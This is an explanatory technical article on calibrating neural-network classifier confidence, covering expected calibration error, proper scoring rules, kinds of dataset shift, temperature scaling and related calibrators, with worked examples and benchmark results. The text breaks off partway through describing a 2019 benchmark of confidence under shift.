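# Calibration of softmax confidence under dataset shift

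## Confidence, calibration and dataset shift

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a meteorologist gave a 70% chance, the meteorologist is calibrated at that level. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and machine learning researchers adopted it because a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, usually attaches a probability to its answer. A hospital might accept a classifier's reading of a scan when that probability is above 99% and send all other scans to a physician. This works only if more than 99% of the accepted readings are correct.

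Most research on the question concerns neural networks, which learn from one set of labelled examples and are then used on inputs from elsewhere. The source is the distribution the training examples came from, and data from it are called in-distribution. The target is the distribution of the inputs the network is used on. Dataset shift is any difference between the two, such as one caused by a new scanner or by fog in front of a camera. Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a single number. It brings confidence close to accuracy on source data but often fails to do so after a shift.

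### From raw scores to confidence

A network that chooses among K classes ends in K real numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the softmax confidence is the probability of that class. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is 0.67. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87. Two networks can therefore predict the same class for every input, and so have the same accuracy, but have quite different confidences.

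Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. This is top-label calibration, the ordinary meaning of "calibration" in this literature, and it concerns only one of the K probabilities.

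Calibration of the whole vector is stricter than top-label calibration. It requires that whenever the network outputs a vector q, each class k is correct with frequency q_k. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) imagine two car camera systems that both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". Top-label calibration does not distinguish between these outputs, although the difference would matter to a driver. They also construct a three-class model that outputs six vectors equally often, each a rearrangement of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its confidence is always 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time, so it is top-label calibrated. But its whole vector is not calibrated. When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), and the errors on the other vectors cancel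 this one in the top-label average.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that confidence can mislead a user who also sees the predicted class, even when the classifier is calibrated in the usual sense. Suppose two kinds of patient, a and b, are equally common. The classifier diagnoses disease 1 in the first kind and disease 2 in the second, both at confidence 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first kind and all of the second. Its average accuracy is 60%, so it is calibrated, but 0.6 is the wrong probability for every patient. (Gupta and Ramdas depart from the usual terminology by calling the ordinary notion "confidence calibration" and reserving "top-label" for a version that must hold separately for each predicted class.) They found a milder case in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten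 classes. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched confidence almost exactly, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one particular class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

Researchers mostly settle for the weaker notion of calibration because the stronger one requires too much data. Gupta and Ramdas note that calibrating the full probability vector, or verifying its calibration, is already infeasible with four or five classes. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments on this subject, has 1,000 classes.

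### Expected calibration error

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n test predictions into M bins by confidence, usually 15 bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin B_m:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other forty have confidence 0.65, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

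ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but comparing its average confidence with its overall accuracy does. This network is overconfident because its average confidence is 0.83 and its accuracy is 0.77. A network with average confidence below its accuracy is underconfident.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the example, the point at confidence 0.65 lies on the diagonal and the point at 0.95 lies 0.10 below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, and the numbers can be very uneven. In Gupta and Ramdas's ResNet-50 experiment, nearly 92% of the predictions had confidence above 0.9 and fell in the top bin, so the other nine tenths of the horizontal axis covered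 only the remaining 8% or so. For this reason, careful papers include a histogram of confidences beside the diagram.

### Scores that reward accuracy and calibration together

A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for telling classes apart. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a collection of half dogs and half cats. The model is calibrated because half of the images are dogs, but its output doesn't depend on the image. The same is true of any model that always outputs the class frequencies.

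Proper scoring rules guard against this. They are penalties whose expected value is smallest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The two commonly used are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Both are usually averaged over the test set, and lower is better.

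Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities minimise) splits into three parts. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, with forecast F and outcome Y equal to 1 or 0, the split is

$$E[(F-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid F])}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[(F - E[Y \mid F])^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}}$$

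Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Resolution measures how much the true frequency varies across forecast values, and higher resolution lowers the score. Reliability is squared miscalibration, so a large value is bad despite the name.

In the example of 100 predictions, the event is that the answer is right. Uncertainty is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.77)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.77)² = 0.0096. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006. The Brier score is therefore 0.1771 − 0.0096 + 0.006 = 0.1735. Replacing every confidence with 0.77, the overall accuracy, reduces reliability and resolution to zero and raises the Brier score to 0.1771. The constant forecast has a better ECE than the network (0 against 0.06) but a slightly worse Brier score.

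The ranking reverses again under NLL, which is about 0.555 for the network and 0.539 for the constant. NLL penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, and the nine wrong answers at confidence 0.95 contribute 3.0 each, almost half of the network's total. Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently, as happens here with only 100 predictions.

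Minimising NLL, the usual way to train classification networks, does not guarantee calibration. The true probabilities minimise NLL over all possible predictors, but a real model can represent only some of them. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example with two equally common classes on a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest NLL is badly miscalibrated. They also prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function of its outputs alone would achieve a better strictly proper score. Post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a trained model's outputs using held-out data, amounts to a search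 for such a function.

### Calibration is not ranking

Calibration is separate from ranking, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. For the 100 predictions it is 0.64. Lowering the sixty confidences of 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the ECE from 0.06 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.64, because the order does not change. A hospital depends on ranking when it sends its least certain fifth of scans to a physician, and on calibration when it weighs the cost of treatment against the probability of disease.

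Better calibration can make ranking worse. Histogram binning is a post-hoc method that replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of it was the best-calibrated method overall but lowered the AUROC in most cases, because it leaves only about ten distinct confidence values and so ties many right and wrong answers. Temperature scaling affects ranking less. With more than two classes, it can slightly change the order of examples, because the effect of temperature on an example's confidence depends on all its logits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the resulting gains in ranking as small.

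### Why estimates of ECE mislead

Calibration is defined over all predictions with exactly the same confidence, but a continuous confidence value almost never occurs twice, so every published ECE is an estimate that pools nearby values. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a worst-case bound on the error of such estimates. For a yes-or-no predictor whose outputs cover some interval around a value c, every estimator has data distributions on which its expected value misses the true squared ECE by essentially c(1 − c)/2 or more. Around c = 0.5 that is 0.125, and no amount of test data reduces it. The result relies on pathological distributions, in which accuracy varies erratically with tiny changes in confidence. Estimation is possible when accuracy varies more smoothly, but the common method has two errors that bias the estimate in opposite directions.

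Binning can hide calibration error because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.92 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. Each half is off by 0.08, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error is never higher than the true error, and that for any fixed set of bins one can construct a case with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also recalibrated VGG16, an image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and measured its error with increasingly fine bins. Fifteen bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

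Small bins tend to inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8, usually the number of correct answers won't be exactly eight, and because ECE takes absolute values, deviations in either direction increase it. The average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is 0.097, compared with about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000 predictions. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions each time and confidences that resembled those of a real network on CIFAR-10. The 15-bin ECE was systematically large, although the true value was zero.

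The size of this second error also depends on how accurate the model is, which makes comparisons between models treacherous. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, derive it for the squared gap, which is easier to handle than the absolute one. In a bin with n_i predictions, the estimate exceeds the true squared gap on average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\Bigl[\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(1-2\delta_i) + V_i\Bigr]$$

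Here α_i is the accuracy in the bin, δ_i the average confidence of right answers minus that of wrong ones, and V_i the variance of confidence within the bin. In a narrow bin δ_i and V_i are close to zero, which leaves α_i(1 − α_i)/n_i. This is largest at an accuracy of 0.5 and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 1. With 400 predictions per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has a root-mean-square gap of 0.025 at an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.011 at 0.95. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of one network whose ECE differed by only 0.009.

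The effect is large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether more accurate networks are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling to ResNets of different sizes and training histories, then plotted ECE against classification error. The relation was nearly linear, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins, even though the predictions were the same. The less accurate models looked worse calibrated with more bins, because the added estimation error affects them most, and better calibrated with fewer bins.

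In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates of ECE than bins of equal width. They also propose using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Choosing a recalibration method with this estimator gave the same choice as a much more careful reference estimate for seven of ten trained networks, compared with three for the standard ECE. Chatterjee and Barber use no bins. For a yes-or-no predictor, they sort the predictions by confidence, take each neighbouring pair, and multiply the two differences between outcome and confidence. The chance errors in the two outcomes are independent and cancel on average, leaving the squared miscalibration near that confidence. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is only slightly lower unless the miscalibration is very irregular.

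A simpler precaution is to report accuracy, NLL and the Brier score alongside ECE, as Minderer and colleagues do. All three can be computed without bins, but NLL and the Brier score depend on both calibration and accuracy.

### Kinds of dataset shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). The standard kinds of dataset shift differ in which of these factors changes.

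Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a classifier of street scenes might be trained on summer photographs and used in winter, but a given picture of a cyclist shows a cyclist in either season. A calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated under such a shift, even though the correct probabilities for each input stay the same. In Gupta and Ramdas's example of two kinds of patient, the classifier's confidence is 0.6 for both, but its true accuracy is 0.2 for one kind and 1.0 for the other. It is calibrated when each kind makes up half of all patients, because its overall accuracy is then 0.6. If the first kind grows to 90% of patients, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 while confidence stays at 0.6, so the classifier becomes badly overconfident.

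Label shift is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, a disease may become more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a classifier was trained on a population where 10% of patients were ill, and a certain set of symptoms is 27 times as common among the ill as among the healthy. The correct probability of illness for a patient with those symptoms is 0.75. In a population where 1% are ill, it is 0.21, so a classifier that still reports 0.75 and predicts illness for these patients will be wrong about four times in five.

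Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates it with classes whose definition depends on a frame of reference. For example, a story about Lyon is domestic news in Paris but foreign news in Brussels. A classifier trained in a Paris newsroom and then used in a Brussels one can assign high confidence to the wrong label, even for stories in its training set.

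Real shifts often mix these kinds. A new hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients, and radiologists who use different criteria to separate benign from malignant.

### The test sets

To measure the effect of shift, researchers need labeled data from the shifted distribution, which they get from corruption benchmarks or natural shifts. A corruption benchmark is an existing test set whose images have been damaged in controlled steps. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, introduced the most widely used one, ImageNet-C, and smaller versions such as the one for CIFAR-10. The images keep their original labels, so this is covariate shift by design, and networks under test should not train on the corruptions. Natural shifts come from differences in how people made or collected the data.

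| Test set | Contents | Size | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images under 15 corruptions (noise, blur, compression and others) at five severities | 75 altered copies of the validation images | Corruption |
| CIFAR-10-C | The same idea for CIFAR-10 | Smaller images, ten classes | Corruption |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure | 10,000 images | Natural |
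| ImageNet-R | Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Images selected because a ResNet-50 found them hard | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Natural, with adversarial selection |

People recognise ImageNet-A images easily, but the images were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so similar networks are almost certain to be overconfident on them. The dataset is also small. Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins, which gives 75 images per bin on ImageNet-A and 400 on the 40,000 ordinary ImageNet images in their evaluation. In a bin where accuracy is 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.058 on ImageNet-A and 0.025 on ordinary ImageNet. Shifted test sets also tend to have lower accuracy, so part of any rise in ECE from clean to shifted data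 may come from the estimator.

Corruption benchmarks grade severity in five steps, so researchers can plot confidence and accuracy at each step and see how they separate. But results on these benchmarks may not transfer to other shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Rohan Taori and colleagues, found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at most. The only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on more diverse data. The study measured accuracy, and calibration might behave differently, but a calibration method that has worked only on blurred and noisy photographs still needs a test on data collected in another place or in another way.

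## Temperature scaling and the overconfident networks of 2017

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. By 2017 the best image classifiers were no longer well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998, misclassified 44.9% of the test images, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy and its ECE was 4.85% (0.0485 on the scale used above). ResNet-110, with 110 layers, misclassified 27.8%, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.53%.

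### Why the newer networks were overconfident

Guo and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and measured the effect on ECE. Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially with depth and width, even as the error rate fell. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, improved calibration. In the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues claim only that these four factors are associated with overconfidence, not that any of them causes it.

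"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" attributes the overconfidence to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the NLL by becoming more confident. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, doubling them cuts the NLL from 0.41 to 0.14. If the second class is correct, the network is wrong and doubling raises the NLL from 1.41 to 2.14. Over many such examples, doubling lowers the average NLL as long as fewer than about 26% of the answers are wrong. It therefore lowers the loss on a training set with almost no errors, but not on test images with an error rate like ResNet-110's.

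The training curves of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fit this account. Test error and test NLL both dropped when Guo and colleagues reduced the learning rate at epoch 250. After that, test NLL rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The temperature needed to calibrate the network rose throughout training.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, examined the same pattern by splitting the validation NLL into calibration error and a remainder that no adjustment of the outputs can remove. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts were lowest at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest total NLL is a compromise between them. They propose choosing the epoch with the lowest NLL after temperature scaling, then applying the scaling. On three image datasets, with ten training runs for each network, this gave a lower test NLL than choosing the epoch by raw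 NLL and scaling afterwards. Overconfidence acquired late in training therefore matters little if the network also gets better at discriminating between classes, provided that suitable held-out data are available to correct it.

### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling has four steps.

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labelled examples from the source and store the logits. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet.
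3. Find the number T > 0 that gives the lowest average NLL on these examples after dividing every logit by T.
4. For each new input, divide the logits by the same T before applying the softmax function.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. With logits 2, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. The method also works with only the network's probabilities, because their logarithms give the same result as the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to yes-or-no forecasts as a test of calibration.

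The mathematics is simpler in terms of β = 1/T. Let z_ik be the logit of class k for held-out example i, and y_i the correct class. The average NLL is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr]$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to β is the average of the example's logits, weighted by the softmax probabilities p_ik at that temperature. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives the optimality condition:

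$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\,z_{ik}$$

At the fitted temperature, the mean logit of the correct class equals the mean softmax-weighted logit. An overconfident network puts almost all the softmax weight on its largest logit, which makes the second mean too high. Raising the temperature T moves weight to the smaller logits until the two means are equal.

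Suppose a two-class network gives every input a logit of 4 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence at T = 1 is 0.98. The mean correct-class logit is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the softmax-weighted logit is 4 times the confidence. The two are equal when the confidence is 0.8, which requires T = 2.89.

The second derivative shows that this minimum is easy to find:

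$$L''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_{k\sim p_i}(z_{ik}) \ge 0$$

Each term is the variance of an example's logits under its softmax probabilities, which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in 1/T. As a function of T, the loss falls to a single minimum and then rises, but it is not convex. Berta and colleagues recommend working with 1/T and finding the zero of the first derivative by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

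Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss has a unique minimum if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. This assumes that correct classes have above-average logits overall, as they do in any useful network. If the network gets every held-out example right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and temperature scaling would make the network completely certain of every answer. A network may get every example in a small held-out set right by luck. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, although this also prevents the method from correcting an underconfident network.

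The optimality condition is equivalent to requiring that, at the fitted temperature, the average entropy of the network's predictions equals their average NLL on the held-out data. The entropy of a prediction is its expected NLL if the predicted probabilities are correct. Both forms of the condition concern averages over one dataset, so they can hold while particular groups of inputs remain miscalibrated.

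For example, suppose half of the inputs have logits 4 and 0 and accuracy 0.8, as before, and the other half have logits 1 and 0 and accuracy 0.7. Calibrating each half separately would require T = 2.89 for the first and T = 1.18 for the second. Fitting a single temperature to all the inputs gives T of about 2.57, with confidences of 0.83 and 0.60. The first half is still slightly overconfident, the second has become underconfident, and the average confidence of 0.71 is below the accuracy of 0.75.

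Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out set. In the example this gives T = 2.02 and confidences of 0.88 and 0.62, but a higher ECE than the standard fit (0.079 compared with 0.065). On eight real image networks the two procedures gave similar temperatures and similar ECE. The standard fit gave temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14, so all eight networks had been overconfident. It reduced ECE from 10.2% to 1.7% for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, but only from 5.3% to 4.6% for a RepVGG-A2 on the same data.

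### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling against several other post-hoc methods. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, is for two classes. It replaces the network's single logit z with az + b, fits a and b on held-out data, and converts the result to a probability. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises squared error. It is more flexible than histogram binning because the data also determine where the steps fall. To apply binning or isotonic regression to K classes, one usually fits a separate calibrator for each class against the others and rescales the K results to sum to one.

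Vector scaling and matrix scaling extend Platt's method to many classes. Vector scaling gives each of the K classes its own multiplier and constant, for 2K parameters in all. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full K × K matrix, so each class's new logit can depend on the original logits of every class. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes and about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

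The table gives a selection of the ECE values that Guo and colleagues measured with 15 bins, in per cent.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 4.99 | 2.66 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.77 | 4.36 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
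| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 | 2.35 | 6.48 |
| Small text network, 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 5.52 | 3.60 |

Temperature scaling was the best method, or close to it, on nearly every image dataset, and it was by far the fastest. It also improved NLL, which is computed without bins, lowering it from 1.50 to 1.04 for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling made the same network worse than no correction did, raising its NLL to 2.56 and its error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. It overfitted the held-out set, which had 5,000 images, about half as many as the method had parameters.

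Some of the ECE values make the methods look better than they are. Histogram binning slightly reduced ResNet-152's ECE on ImageNet, but because it calibrates each class separately, it changed many predictions and raised the error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%.

Vector scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, but Guo and colleagues found that the multipliers it learned were nearly equal across classes, so it did almost the same thing as temperature scaling. They concluded that a network's miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that one number captures most of it.

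### What dividing by T preserves

Dividing an input's logits by a positive temperature preserves their order, so the class ranking and the accuracy are the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction always preserves the predicted class. Any map Wz + b that does so must multiply all logits by one positive number and add the same amount to each, and softmax ignores the added amount. A more flexible calibrator must therefore either change some predictions or be nonlinear, for instance by using a second network to choose a temperature for each input.

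Raising T always lowers the confidence of a given input and raises the entropy of its probabilities (unless all its logits are equal). But the average probability of a class over many inputs can rise or fall. Suppose there are two classes, and half of the inputs favour class A with a logit lead of 10 while the other half favour class B with a lead of 2. The average probability of A is 0.56 at T = 1 and 0.64 at T = 5, although every prediction has become less certain. Anyone who adds up probabilities to estimate how many patients have a disease should therefore check the total again after scaling.

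The order of different inputs by confidence is a separate matter. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap Δ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

An input with a larger gap has higher confidence at every temperature, so the order never changes. With more classes there is one exponential term in the denominator for each competing class, and the order can change. Compare one input with logits (3, 0, 0) and another with logits (2, 0, −20):

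| Logits | T = 1 | T = 1.44 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.691 |
| (2, 0, −20) | 0.881 | 0.800 | 0.731 |

Temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the lower confidence. In one example, the first input has two competing classes, each with a logit 3 below the top class, while the second has only one serious competitor, with a logit 2 below. As the temperature rises, the number of competitors matters more relative to the distance to the nearest one, and the confidence ranking of the two inputs reverses at T = 1/ln 2, about 1.44. If these inputs were scans, a hospital that sends its least confident scans to a physician would send the second before the first at T = 1, but the first before the second at T = 2.

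Changing the temperature can reverse the confidence ranking of any two inputs whose confidence curves cross, but a fitted temperature T reverses only the pairs that cross between 1 and T, so its effect on ranking is small. When ranking is the main concern, T can be chosen to improve it. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) does this by tuning T on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, though the resulting temperature may not give calibrated probabilities. Temperature has no effect on the ranking when inputs are ranked by their largest logit or by the gap between their two largest logits.

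Reordering also affects systems that output every class whose probability exceeds some threshold. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) gives an example in which one input has probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and another has (3/4, 1/4, 0). At T = 1, any threshold low enough to include the 1/4 also includes all three classes of the first input. At a very high temperature, the second input's probabilities approach (1/2, 1/2, 0), and a threshold of 0.4 includes its two plausible classes and none of the first input's. In the paper's experiments, calibrated networks produced smaller sets of classes.

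### Where a single temperature falls short without any shift

Temperature scaling can fail even on source data. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, analyse networks that fit every training example with high confidence and whose logits barely change near those examples. They assume that some classes overlap, so the same input could belong to more than one.

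Suppose there are 100 classes, and an input that is equally likely to be a wolf or a husky lies next to a training image labelled "wolf". The correct probabilities are 0.5 for each. The network gives "wolf" a high logit and the other 99 classes roughly equal low ones. Temperature scaling can lower the probability of "wolf", but it spreads the difference almost evenly over the other 99 classes. The lowest expected NLL it can reach on such inputs is 2.99, with 0.5 on "wolf" and 0.005 on "husky", whereas the correct probabilities give 0.69. Chidambaram and Ge prove that for a fixed degree of overlap between classes, this excess NLL grows in proportion to the log of the number of classes, as it does for uniform guessing, even if one chooses the temperature knowing the true probabilities.

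The theorem concerns the whole probability vector for each input, not only the top label. In the example, the confidence of 0.5 in "wolf" is exactly right, but the probabilities of the remaining classes are wrong.

Their experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. They trained image networks on data in which they had switched up to half of the labels between paired classes. After temperature scaling, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.23 without switched labels and 0.55 with half of them switched. A well-fitted temperature should not give results this poor. A very large T gives every class a probability of 1/K and an NLL of log K, which is 4.61 for CIFAR-100, so the best T should do at least about as well. But the reported NLL on CIFAR-100 was 5.50 even without switched labels.

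A software fault may be responsible. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that this code sometimes failed to converge. Across 1,365 experiments with tabular data, the code raised test NLL by 0.028 on average, while a sound implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The maintainers have since fixed the code, but published comparisons that used the old version may understate how well temperature scaling works.

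### Calibrators with more parameters

There is a theoretical reason to use more than one parameter. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues show that temperature scaling can remove all calibration error from a linear classifier when two equally common classes have normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. If the covariances differ, they show in *Structured Matrix Scaling* that the best correction also includes the square of the logit and a constant, so no temperature can reproduce it.

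Guo and colleagues expected any calibrator with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small held-out set, even with a penalty on its parameters. Structured matrix scaling (SMS) shows that a well-designed penalty can prevent this. It applies temperature scaling first, then fits a full matrix with separate penalties on the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and the constants. The penalties are stronger when there are many classes or few held-out examples, so the method stays close to temperature scaling unless the data support a more complex fit.

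Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of calibrators in *CalArena*, using nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. They ranked the methods by improvement in Brier score, because post-hoc adjustment cannot add information about the classes, so any improvement must come from better calibration. SMS ranked first on average for problems with more than two classes. In the 20 image experiments without ImageNet, it beat nearly 95% of the competing methods on average. Matrix scaling without a penalty was barely better than temperature scaling. Binning methods often reduced ECE but worsened the Brier score.

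These rankings do not show the size of the differences. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the NLL of ResNet-110 by 0.602 and SMS lowered it by 0.608. Across four deep networks on that dataset, the reduction from SMS was at most 7% larger than the reduction from temperature scaling. The difference was large only for the old LeNet-5, where SMS lowered the NLL by 0.273 and temperature scaling by 0.134. This supports the 2017 conclusion that one number can correct most of the miscalibration of deep image networks, at least on data from the source distribution. All these calibrators, including SMS, rely on an assumption that Guo and colleagues stated in 2017, that the held-out examples and the inputs the network receives in use come from the same distribution.

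## The 2019 benchmark of confidence under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images, text, advertising records and DNA sequences, fitted temperatures on held-out source data, and tested the classifiers on inputs that differed more and more from the source. They compared temperature scaling with six other ways of producing a probability, most of which require more computation.

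### Methods and data

| Method | How it produces probabilities | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Softmax on the network's own logits | One run |
| Temperature scaling | The same, after dividing the logits by T | One run |
| Deep ensemble | Average over ten networks that started training from different random weights | Ten runs, and ten networks to store |
| Dropout | Average over many runs of one network, each with a random part of its units switched off | 128 runs in the image tests |
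| Variational inference | Training learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and prediction averages over random draws of the weights | 128 runs in the image tests, twice the storage |
| Last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference | The same two methods, with randomness only in the final layer | Little more than one run |

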